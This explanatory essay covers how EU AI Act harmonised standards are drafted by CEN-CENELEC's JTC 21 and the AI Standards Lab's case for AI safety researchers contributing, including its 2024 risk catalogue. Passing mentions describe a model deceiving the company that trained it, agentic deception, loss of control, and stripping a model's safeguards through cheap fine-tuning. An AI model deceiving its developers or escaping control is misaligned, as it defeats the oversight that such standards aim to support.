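# Ariel Gil and the AI Standards Lab: the case for AI safety expertise in EU standards

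## How the EU AI Act leaves technical detail to standards

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, places few requirements on most systems, and has a middle category of high-risk systems, whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants is one example. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The Act specifies the results they must achieve but relies on technical standards for the methods. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are still drafting most of these standards.

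Ariel Gil co-founded the AI Standards Lab in 2023. Gil and colleagues such as Koen Holtman argue that AI safety researchers, who study how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, should help write those standards. How much these researchers could achieve depends on the standards' legal force and on the stages at which outsiders can still change the text.

### Outcomes in the law, methods in the standard

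Since 1985, EU product laws have kept to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission, the EU's executive, recalled in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) explain how this works for AI in a guide that Hadrien Pouget first compiled and that Holtman and Tekla Emborg, of the Future of Life Institute, updated in 2025. The legislator specifies the safety outcomes and requires providers to reach them by generally acknowledged, state-of-the-art methods, but the Act does not describe those methods. Technical experts are supposed to specify them and revise them when the state of the art changes.

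"State of the art" has a narrower meaning here than a researcher might expect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the formal order for the standards, defines it as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and accepted in the field as good practice. It need not include research that is still experimental, so a safety technique that one laboratory has tried on two models would probably not qualify.

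A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a body such as CEN or CENELEC writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Its legal weight comes from a rule called presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities and courts presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the subject, an authority that disagrees has to prove that the system does not meet those requirements. The Code of Practice, the voluntary document for providers of general-purpose AI models such as large language models, does not give providers this presumption.

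Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may interpret the Act itself, with help from lawyers, handbooks or an industry alliance's guide, and Pouget and colleagues point out that such guides may appear sooner or fit a particular product better. But the provider then has to defend its interpretation if an authority challenges it. This legal risk gives providers a strong reason to follow the harmonised standard instead, so the standard can become normal practice.

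### What the Commission ordered

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, independent of the EU institutions. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*, their members are 43 national bodies from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, to draft the standards.

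The Commission has asked them for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring of products already on the market
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules

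All ten concern high-risk systems. The request leaves out the Act's separate duties for general-purpose AI models, but *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says the standards should still work for high-risk systems that contain such models.

### From request to citation

The process has six steps, beginning with the Commission's request. The Commission drafts it, consults the standards organisations and other interested parties, and needs the approval of representatives of EU governments. CEN and CENELEC may refuse the request, but they usually accept, even when they doubt the deadline. They accepted the first AI request in 2023, and the Commission replaced it in June 2025 with a version that matches the final text of the Act. The request sets the scope of the work, so a topic it omits can't be covered without another request.

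JTC 21's working groups then draft the standards. A draft moves forward only when the experts agree unanimously or at least reach a consensus, so sustained opposition can delay it. The JRC reported in 2024 that the committee had struggled to agree on which documents to write and what each should cover.

European committees prefer to build on international standards from ISO and IEC, partly because world trade rules discourage countries from using standards as trade barriers. This has worked less well than usual for AI. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because the standard and the Act are based on different ideas of risk. According to the JRC, international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act is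 meant to protect the individuals whom the system might harm.

European Commission officials attend the meetings at this stage, and the Commission says seven of them are registered with JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and warn of problems but do not draft or vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

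The third step is the enquiry, in which the national bodies vote on the finished draft and send comments. Anyone can comment through a national body, though it isn't always cheap. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German body's catalogue entry for the draft standard on quality management, lists a comment period that ended on 20 April 2026 and a price from €149.80. The working group then has to deal with the comments, which often conflict. It can look for a compromise or reject a comment, but the country behind a rejected comment may later vote no. Very negative feedback can force a rewrite and a second enquiry.

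Pouget and colleagues also mention the option of deleting whatever has proved too controversial. Each harmonised standard must carry an annex that maps its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists what it fails to cover, and the presumption of conformity applies only to what the standard covers. If a hard topic is deleted during enquiry, each provider must therefore again interpret the Act's requirements on that topic for itself.

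In the fourth step, the formal vote, the national bodies accept the revised text, with minor comments at most, or reject it and send it back for more drafting. CEN and CENELEC have loosened this sequence for the AI standards because the work was running late (the Act, after an amendment in 2026, will take full effect only in 2028). In October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), their technical boards asked for a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The boards also decided that a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the formal vote. In that case, comments from the enquiry wait for the next version of the standard, so even a good comment from a newcomer at that stage comes too late for the first edition. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned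 that the changes could undermine consensus.

Publication, the fifth step, changes little in the text. CEN and CENELEC normally sell their standards through the national bodies, but in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission reads the ruling as applying only after a standard is cited, so that it doesn't cover drafts or minutes.

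In the last step, the Commission checks the published standard against the request and the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object formally, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. If a standard falls short, the Commission may also write "common specifications" to replace it. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient.

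The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November on a complaint by a campaign group, describes this last check as a meaningful review of substance, though the Ombudsman also urged more openness. The Commission can refuse a standard that fails to deliver what the Act requires, but it says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets those requirements. So when several methods would satisfy the law, the people drafting the standard choose among them.

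One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has now been through all six steps. It was approved in June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC announced its publication that July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert lists 14 October 2026 as the date of its entry into force as a harmonised standard, after the Commission's citation.

### Who sits at the drafting table

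People usually join European standards work through a national standards body. Each body has a committee that follows the European committee's work and decides the country's position on it. *How are standards drafted*, from Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents smaller firms, calls this a national mirror committee. Companies, public authorities, universities and campaign groups can all join, typically for a fee. The committee can appoint some of its members as experts in the European working groups.

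Under CEN's rules, experts act in a personal capacity and do not formally represent anyone, though they must keep in touch with their national body and its positions. A code of conduct commits them to work for the net benefit of the European community. Pouget and colleagues observe that this may mean setting aside the preferences of whoever pays their salary and travel. It is hard to know from outside how strictly experts follow the code.

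EU law also entitles certain European associations to take part on behalf of small firms, consumers, trade unions and the environment, and the EU budget supports them. The consumer body ANEC, for example, receives on average €1.37 million a year in operating grants for all its standards work, not only AI. These associations can be influential. SBS chairs the working group that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

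CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts. Austrian Standards' *Participate in Committees* lists technical competence, good English, and their own time and money among the things experts need. Employers usually cover the cost, which is one reason for the complaint that large technology companies dominate the committees. StandICT, an EU-backed programme, has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts. That is an average of less than €8,000 each, enough for travel and some weeks of work but not for a job. The European Commission says the programme's next call will focus on AI and harmonised standards.

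Experts must also keep ongoing discussions and the contents of working drafts confidential. The code of conduct bars them from disclosing who else took part, or whom those people work for, without consent. Confidentiality constrains researchers, who are used to circulating drafts and asking colleagues for criticism. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub recalls that following the work from outside used to mean piecing together fragments of minutes and work programmes. The first public drafts have made the work somewhat easier to follow.

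Contributors assign CEN and CENELEC the right to exploit what they submit, but they may still use their own contributions for their own purposes as long as this does not harm the exploitation of the common work. So a group can publish a method and also offer it to the committee.

### What "acceptable" might mean

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, leaves much for a standard to supply. It requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures that identify, reduce or control risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 8 adds that this judgement must take account of the state of the art.

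Suppose a company finds that its software for ranking job applicants marks down people with gaps in their employment. Retraining the model reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. The Act sets no numerical limit for the remaining effect, nor does it specify whether the company, the employer or the applicants must find it acceptable.

According to Pouget and colleagues, a standard could settle that last question and describe how to reach the judgement, for instance through a team that combines knowledge of hiring, of what society expects of it, and of current AI techniques. It could specify when the company ought to consult the people affected, how to design the consultation, and which techniques to use to estimate the remaining risk. It could also provide checklists of hazards that a competent practitioner should already know about, so that a company could not plead ignorance of them.

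A single numerical limit on risk probably would not work for high-risk AI, which covers too many kinds of system, most of them too new. In food safety, experts can declare the risk of lead poisoning from a given food acceptable if a laboratory test on a representative sample finds less than a stated concentration of lead. A non-expert can apply that rule. It works because the product is familiar, the test is well proven, and decades of experience connect the measurement to the harm. The Commission's JRC takes a similar view of AI standards. It says they need not prescribe particular measures for every system, but should set clear requirements for the process and its outcomes, and that providers should show by testing that their measures work.

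This is a problem for the drafters because the checklist that the European Commission plans to use for its final review calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. It also calls for requirements on the product's design and properties rather than on the provider's competence or resources. An instruction to assemble a suitably qualified team and let it decide could well fail on both counts. The request does allow specifications based on processes and methods, so the standard can still include expert judgement, but the drafters have to specify what evidence the team must examine, which tests it must run, and what result would oblige it to withhold approval. Writing those specifications for an AI system requires someone who knows how such systems fail.

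## The case made by Gil and the AI Standards Lab

Gil trained as a mechatronics engineer and was an early member of a start-up that built a partly autonomous robot for eye surgery. On the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, another user asked for examples of industries in which people were confused about what "safety" would require. Gil suggested medical robotics. Medical standards covered little machine learning, so companies had to work out their own safety reasoning and convince the US Food and Drug Administration of it. Many avoided that risk by building robots that a surgeon controls or by using classical algorithms instead of deep learning. The usual alternative was to wait for another company's product to reach the market and then copy the approach, but no fully autonomous surgical robot had reached the market.

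This is one engineer's recollection, but it illustrates how much a gap in a standard can matter. Filling the gap may not have made patients safer, since the companies Gil described became more cautious when the standards contained no guidance and they had to persuade the regulator themselves. JTC 21 will write standards for the AI Act in any case, and Gil and colleagues want people who study AI failures to supply some of the content.

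### The argument, premise by premise

The people around the lab have made their case in pieces, in forum posts, job adverts and a technical catalogue. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Standards will fix the concrete requirements that the Act leaves open. Pouget and colleagues, whose guide Holtman helped to update, state this outright. So did Holtman's project team in a summary published by AI Safety Camp (2023), a volunteer research programme.
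2. Regulators will enforce the law against those standards. In a recruitment post of December 2023, the AI Standards Lab offered to help researchers get their results into "official AI safety standards that will be enforced by market regulators".
3. AI safety research holds knowledge that the drafts need. The lab mostly implies this. In another job advert, the AI Standards Lab described its main value as speeding up the work and making sure that standards reflect the latest technical insights, which suggests that they might otherwise lag behind.
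4. Writers can turn that knowledge into text that a committee can adopt. Holtman's team reported that the camp had proved its process could scale, and the lab's 2024 catalogue lets outsiders judge the product.
5. AI safety researchers should therefore contribute. The recruitment post invites them to, without arguing that this is the best use of their time.

The lab's wording on enforcement is a little too strong. Regulators enforce the Act itself, and the standards are voluntary, so the people who write them influence providers only indirectly.

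Holtman, writing as a member of JTC 21, has gone further and argued that experts on a committee can always block a system by not agreeing on how to show it is safe. A forum user had objected that no one knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe, and that experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. Holtman replied that if the experts cannot agree on any evidence-based method for showing that a system is safe enough, the standard will contain no way for that system to comply. Where the law requires compliance with the standard, the provider could then never ship the system to the EU or, if it is an online system, make it available to EU residents. Holtman expected the worst cases to be the easiest, since experts would soon agree that they had no method for a technology known to be wildly unpredictable.

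On this view, a safety researcher on the committee could do some good just by refusing to approve a weak test. But Holtman's reasoning assumes a law that makes the standard compulsory, and the AI Act does not make it so. Holtman acknowledged in the same comment that the Act gives providers other options, but insisted that none of them lets a provider avoid all expert scrutiny. Losing the presumption of conformity is a disadvantage for a provider, but much less severe than a ban.

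It is harder to check whether the drafts need safety researchers' knowledge, because a proper test would compare JTC 21's working drafts with the research literature, and the confidentiality rules stop members from publishing such a comparison. The European Commission's review in February 2025 criticized the drafts' level of detail. This fits the lab's view, but the drafters may have lacked time rather than knowledge.

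The conclusion also depends on what the researchers would otherwise be doing. In a comment about AI safety in China on the forum LessWrong, Gil, writing as Ariel G., doubted that the field was short of people, since those in it did not seem to know what to do with more. If that was right, standards work would have taken little away from the field's research. But the comment was a passing remark, and it concerned newcomers more than established researchers, whose knowledge the drafts would presumably need most.

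### From a camp project to a funded lab

The lab began as an AI Safety Camp project that ran online from 4 March to 18 June 2023. Holtman led the project, titled "Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI Regulation". Its seven other participants, including Gil, were expected to work at least ten hours a week. When applications opened, the organisers could not promise stipends because a grant had fallen through.

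According to the AI Safety Camp summary, the team turned findings from academic papers into draft text for standards, mainly on risk management for general-purpose AI. The members wanted the text to fit within the legal scope of the AI Act and to reduce existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They contrasted the Act with the idea, still popular in the United States, that voluntary guidelines would be enough. They also coordinated with people writing safety standards around NIST, the US standards agency.

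Four days before the camp ended, the European Parliament voted for its version of the Act, which was only a negotiating position. Gil posted about the vote on the EA Forum and, with slight changes, on LessWrong. Gil wrote that the Act had started as a typical piece of EU regulation, meant to uphold values such as fairness, transparency and democracy. Revisions and some lobbying had since added language on general-purpose AI and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), which Gil thought made the Act somewhat more useful against existential risk. Gil had watched the debate on 13 June and had not expected existential risk to be so mainstream. The posts help to explain the team's optimism, because politicians seemed to be taking up its main concern while the standards were still unfinished.

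The team planned a second phase of writing, open to new contributors, for the rest of 2023. On 22 December, *Open positions* (Holtman, 2023) advertised on the Alignment Forum for two or three full-time research analysts, at $25 to $35 an hour for eight to twelve months. Applicants needed strong technical writing and experience in a field such as machine learning or safety engineering, but did not have to live in the EU. The post also appears on the EA Forum and on Gil's LessWrong profile, the latter suggesting that Gil was probably a co-author. Because the post uses "we" for the lab throughout, its claims are best credited to the lab and not to Gil alone.

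At that point the lab was still securing the money to expand. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a $200,000 grant for AI standards and risk management frameworks, according to its partner foundation, Good Ventures. Gil puts the lab's total funding at more than $1 million. At the advertised wages, $1 million would pay one analyst to work full-time for roughly sixteen years, if the lab had no other costs. So the lab could pay people to write, which the European system mostly can't do.

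The lab is now a tax-exempt charity under US law, and Gil describes it as a key contributor to the final Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Gil has since moved to an advisory and board role to concentrate on technical research, and is Technical Research Manager at Pivotal Research, an AI safety organisation. Gil's current interests include AI control (the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might work against their users) and how automated safety research could fail.

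### How the lab writes a contribution

An analyst at the lab starts by reading research on risks the lab has already prioritized and talking to experts. The analyst also has some room to suggest further topics.

The lab also planned to reuse existing work, mainly a risk management "profile" from the University of California, Berkeley. Tony Barrett and colleagues there had planned it as a set of best practices for developers of cutting-edge, increasingly general-purpose AI, according to BERI's *Research Assistant for AI Standards Development* (2022), a job advert from a nonprofit that supported the project. Barrett was also an outside collaborator on Holtman's camp project. In the recruitment post, the lab said it would convert the relevant sections of the profile's first version into contributions to JTC 21. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* announced version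 1.1 of the profile as the first annual update, so anything the lab took from version 1.0 would need checking against later versions.

The lab's analysts then use an internal style guide to translate terms from different fields into vocabulary that standards committees recognise. Some international standards use "hazard" for what the lab calls a risk source, while some databases of AI dangers call it a "risk". In standards work, though, "risk" usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. If a contribution mixed these terms, an engineer could not tell whether to look for a possible cause or estimate a probability.

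The analyst then writes a "risk checklist" of risk sources, the harms they could lead to, and the measures that could manage them. An engineer who goes through it is less likely to overlook a danger that others have already found. The checklist also gives an auditor specific items to ask about, although a company can tick off every item and still handle some of them badly.

Finally, someone has to bring the text to the committee. During the camp, Holtman and some of the outside collaborators, who were already members of JTC 21, did this. The AI Standards Lab later advertised that strong candidates might get a place on the committee to propose and defend the lab's contributions. They had to live in the EU or one of seven other listed countries, such as Norway or Turkey. They also needed "good rhetoric skills", which suggests that the lab did not expect its texts to be accepted on technical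 merit alone.

### The catalogue of 2024

The lab has also published text of this kind for anyone to use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) presents a catalogue for general-purpose AI systems, which contain at least one general-purpose AI model. Gil and Holtman are among its six authors. The catalogue takes up more than forty pages and follows a system from development through evaluation to deployment, with further parts on attacks, agentic behaviour such as deception, cybersecurity, and effects on society.

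Each entry has a label, a title and a short description in the style of a dictionary or introductory textbook. The label marks the entry as either a risk source, which can give rise to risk, or a risk management measure, which is meant to reduce it. Some measures create risks of their own, which the authors also list. Adversarial training, for example, means training a model on inputs designed to fool it so that it learns to handle them. Continuing it for too long can make the model less robust on new data, and the authors list this as a separate risk source.

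The part on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task, has, for example, eight risk sources and only three measures among its eleven entries. One of the three measures, a way to give openly released models safeguards that later training cannot easily remove, is labelled "experimental".

Gipiškis and colleagues quote the European Commission's definition of the state of the art, which does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. They believe that knowledge of the risk sources in their catalogue already meets this definition, but they don't claim the same for all the measures. A standard could therefore require providers to look for well-documented risks, but it would be harder for one to require the newest measures. So safety researchers probably have more to offer JTC 21 on how AI systems fail than on how to fix them.

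The authors kept the descriptions neutral between legal regimes. They explain each measure but not whether or when a provider should use it, so that a committee in any country can add its own rules. The descriptions aren't completely neutral, because the authors chose terms that match the EU AI Act. The authors also acknowledge that any workable regulation needs the guidance they left out on when to use each measure.

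The catalogue's entries are, unusually, in the public domain, so anyone may copy or change them without naming the lab. They also avoid wording whose copyright belongs to others. This removes a practical obstacle, because contributors cannot assign to CEN and CENELEC rights that belong to a journal or another author. But the public domain status also makes the lab's influence hard to trace, because a standard can use a sentence from the catalogue without citing it.

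This collection overlaps with others, such as the AI Risk Repository, a broad directory of AI risks. Gipiškis and colleagues say their collection differs from the Repository by adding measures from the literature and letting committees paste the text directly. They mostly left out measures that ISO/IEC 42001 and similar standards already cover.

The authors say that the catalogue is not exhaustive and warn that no list derived from it will be either. They do not rank the risks by likelihood or severity, which each provider has to work out for its own system. They also do not try to settle when the remaining risk is acceptable, which Article 9 leaves open. They call this decision arguably the hardest step of the process because it combines technical and moral judgement, and they think a provider's engineers and managers should not make the moral judgement alone.

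### One entry, from finding to text

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Many benchmarks have their questions and answers online, so a developer who collects training data from the web can include them by accident. The model then scores well because it was trained on the answers. Developers can check for this by searching the training data for the wording of the benchmark questions, but researchers have found that this search can miss translated copies. A model may still benefit from training on a benchmark in another language.

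The catalogue lists this finding as a risk source called "Cross-lingual data contamination". Gipiškis and colleagues write that models trained on text in several languages may contain contamination that translation obscures. In the simplest case, a translated benchmark ends up in the training data. They add that detection methods may miss the contamination, which gives false assurance that the model has learned a general skill.

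The description is only a few sentences long because the authors left out the experiment. They cite the research but name no models, languages or scores. This makes the entry easy to use in a checklist, but readers can't tell how common the problem is or how much it inflates scores.

A requirement would need more than this. Suppose the company that sells software for ranking job applicants built it on a language model and cites a public benchmark as evidence that the software is accurate. A JTC 21 drafter could require the company to search the training data for translated copies of the benchmark. If the company bought the model and cannot see that data, the drafter could instead require it to repeat the test with newly written questions. The drafter would also have to decide how large a drop in score counts as a sign of contamination, and what the company must do if it finds one.

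## Whether the standards reach the most advanced AI models, and when

The lab wrote its catalogue for general-purpose AI, but the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards only for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models when the note was last updated on 21 October 2026. So the first premise of the lab's argument, that standards will set the Act's concrete requirements, does not yet hold for the models that most worried Holtman's camp team.

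The standards that JTC 21 is drafting can apply indirectly to an advanced AI model when a company builds it into a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants. But the worst harms that safety researchers study can occur without such a system. For example, someone might ask a general chatbot for help with a biological weapon, or a model might deceive the company that trained it. The standards would normally not apply in either case.

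### A code in place of a standard

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Commission had issued its first standards request more than a year before the final Act appeared in July 2024.

The new chapter took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers needed more detailed guidance. Article 53 of the Act lets them rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts led the working groups that drafted the Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025.

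The Code's safety and security chapter is for the most advanced models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Examples of such risks in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) include help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over a model, and damage to democratic processes. These risks are much closer to the lab's concerns than those of most high-risk systems. A company that signs the chapter commits to writing a safety framework, assessing and reducing its models' systemic risks, deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reporting serious incidents.

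The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of these commitments, Commitment 8, which obliges a company to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing how it manages systemic risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The company must describe the allocation in its safety framework, give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report analyses the wording by the usual methods of EU law, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist. If companies need this much guidance to allocate responsibilities, the Code also leaves much of the detail for others to write.

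Gil's statement that the lab was a "key contributor" to the final Code is the lab's own assessment. Gil does not specify which passages the lab worked on, and it is hard to judge how much any one contributor mattered in a document with many. The claim is plausible, since the lab had already published a long catalogue on the same subject. If it is right, the lab has probably influenced the rules for advanced models more through the Code than through JTC 21.

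The Code also matters sooner than the standards. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. There was still no harmonised standard for these models.

A defender of the lab's original plan could reply that a standard for general-purpose models may still come. Under the Act, a general-purpose model that met a harmonised standard would get the presumption of conformity, just as a high-risk system does. The European Commission says that the standards "currently" in development are limited to high-risk systems, which does not rule out later ones. Drafters could take much of the content from the Code and the lab's catalogue. Companies would have a reason to follow the standard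 that they lack with the Code, because the Code cannot give them the presumption of conformity.

But the Commission would first have to write a new request and get it approved. The process took 41 months for the first AI request, from the request in May 2023 to the first citation of a standard in October 2026. If the Commission made a request for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the process took as long, the first citation would come in June 2030. It might go faster, because JTC 21 already exists and the Code could serve as a first draft. Still, a researcher who wants to influence the models of the next two years would do better to work on the Code and the guidance around it.

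### Missed deadlines and a first standard

The Commission originally wanted the high-risk standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025.

CEN-CENELEC introduced the small drafting group and the option of skipping the formal vote in October 2025, as it aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. It called the measures exceptional and temporary, and promised that the working groups would still see and comment on each draft before the enquiry.

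The committee members who worried that consensus would suffer also warned of serious unintended consequences, according to CMS. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith saw these debates as reflecting a genuine conflict between meeting the law's deadline and producing sound standards with broad support.

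The committee met in Copenhagen that November, with about 200 registered participants. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the European Trade Union Confederation acts as secretariat, reports that Commission officials told the committee the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The newsletter also included a request for more contributions to the draft on datasets. The officials' statement is some of the best evidence for the lab's claim that the drafts need outside knowledge, because the Commission ordered the standards. But the officials may have meant people who can write testable requirements, or who know about cybersecurity or data quality, more than people who study catastrophic risk.

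The committee seems to have had more text on risk management, the lab's subject, than it could use. To finish the risk management standard sooner, it set aside some earlier contributions and planned to turn them into a separate "Risk Catalogue" in 2026. The newsletter does not name the contributors, so it is unclear whether the lab's text is among them.

The project has probably continued under another name. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a Luxembourg data sheet dated July 2026, lists a "Check List for AI Risks Management" among the documents in development. This resembles what the lab calls a risk checklist. But the document is planned as a technical report, which contains no requirements, so a provider could ignore it and still claim the presumption of conformity under the main standard.

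The quality management draft was the first to go out for public comment. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*, and closed in January. The ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft failed because too few national bodies voted for it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population under the weighted count. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments, and the committee set aside five days in London in March to go through the disputed ones.

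The German catalogue's 20 April deadline for comments suggests that a second enquiry followed before the standard's publication in July. The failed vote shows that the national bodies were still willing to stop a draft they disliked, despite time pressure. It is weaker evidence about the small drafting group, because this draft was almost ready for enquiry when the boards created the group.

The other standards are further behind. The table combines the two ETUC newsletters for the winter of 2025–26 with later lists from Portail Qualité and the European Parliament. The later lists do not give the exact stage of each draft.

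| Subject | Winter 2025–26 | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | First enquiry failed | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft complete, with the Commission before enquiry | In development |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | Draft with the Commission before enquiry | In development, now as three drafts |
| Accuracy and robustness | Draft about to go to the Commission | In development, but not on Luxembourg's list of major drafts |
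| Cybersecurity | Extensive redraft after a Commission review | In development |
| Bias, and quality of datasets | In revision, due at the Commission by 15 June | In development |
| Conformity assessment | Relaunched drafting team, enquiry planned for February | In development |

CEN and CENELEC will therefore probably miss their target of late 2026 for most of the set.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to allow time for the standards. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules should apply only once standards and other support were available. Parliament chose fixed dates instead, approving the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. According to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, these dates replace the original start in August 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems,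 such as software for hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by other EU laws. Many older guides to the Act still give the old dates.

Because the dates are fixed, the rules could still take effect before the standards are ready. The quality management standard took 349 days from the start of its first enquiry to its citation. At that pace, another draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, which would leave companies no time to adapt. A draft that passes at the first attempt could be quicker.

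The postponement has kept some drafts open longer than planned, but it has not reopened those that are nearly complete, so a researcher who joins now may have the most influence on second editions.

### What a standard could say about advanced models

Even with a request and a generous deadline, drafters would need to know what to put in a standard for advanced models. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about this. Some write standards, some work for competing organisations such as industry consortia, and others use standards in governments or companies. Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness in large language models as their case study because fairness is a relatively mature subject in AI policy that the newest models have made harder.

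Bias is easiest to measure in software that does one task. Suppose a program shortlists 50 of every 100 men who apply for a job, but only 35 of every 100 women. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate may indicate discrimination. The women's rate here is 70% of the men's, so the program may be discriminating against women. Its developers could rebalance the training data, adjust the training or correct the results afterwards.

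A language model writes text for many purposes, and often there are no applicants to count. A drafter would have to decide which answers to compare, for which groups and in which languages. Developers also update their models often, so test results can soon be out of date. Any bias left in a model can spread to every product built on it.

Countries also disagree about what is fair. One interviewee said that a system following the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. Many of the experts doubted that standards bodies, which expect members to argue on technical grounds, could settle questions of value. One international document on bias avoids this problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy.

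ISO standards also take 18 to 36 months to develop and need consensus, which is hard to reach on methods that researchers are still inventing. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should deal with well-established, "trailing-edge" issues and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons. They expect a standard for advanced AI to set out the process and a separate, more detailed specification to list the tests to run, whereas a standard for shipping containers can itself specify the dimensions and performance that a manufacturer needs.

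Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. Newer organisations could replace the standards bodies, as happened with the internet. But internet companies needed common standards for their networks to connect, whereas AI companies have less reason to agree on strict safety standards unless someone puts pressure on them. The established bodies could also use their existing fast-track procedures more, but they think this would weaken scrutiny and still be too slow.

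Their evidence comes only from fairness, an unusually contested topic, and they say it may not generalise. Hardly anyone disputes that a model should not help build a biological weapon, so a committee might agree on that aim more easily, but it would still need a reliable test. They studied mainly international bodies, but expect some of CEN and CENELEC's work for the AI Act to need the same kind of technical supplement.

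Much of the catalogue describes well-documented risk sources, which Roberts and Ziosi would presumably count as trailing-edge, so the argument weakens the lab's case less than it may seem to.

Someone would still have to write the detailed tests and maintain them. Paskov and colleagues, from the research organisation RAND and the think tank Interface, proposed an EU taskforce for this in November 2024. The Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and the results could lead the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to demand safety measures or take a model off the market. Yet there were no agreed standards for a good evaluation. Paskov and colleagues wanted evaluations to have four qualities:

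- *Internal validity* means that the result is true of the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method. Changing the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and one benchmark gave noisy results over ten runs even with the same wording.
- *External validity* means that the result also holds outside the test. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but not what it would do after someone had cheaply removed its safeguards by further training.
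- *Reproducibility* means that someone else gets consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.
- *Portability* means that different organisations can run the evaluation easily on their own equipment.

For internal validity, they suggest requiring evidence that the test questions were not in the training data, a problem the lab describes in its entry on contamination. They also warn that rigid standards could do harm, because models gain new abilities and benchmarks leak into training data over time. Their proposed taskforce of vetted independent researchers would therefore keep the evaluation standards up to date. Holtman was among those who commented on the paper.

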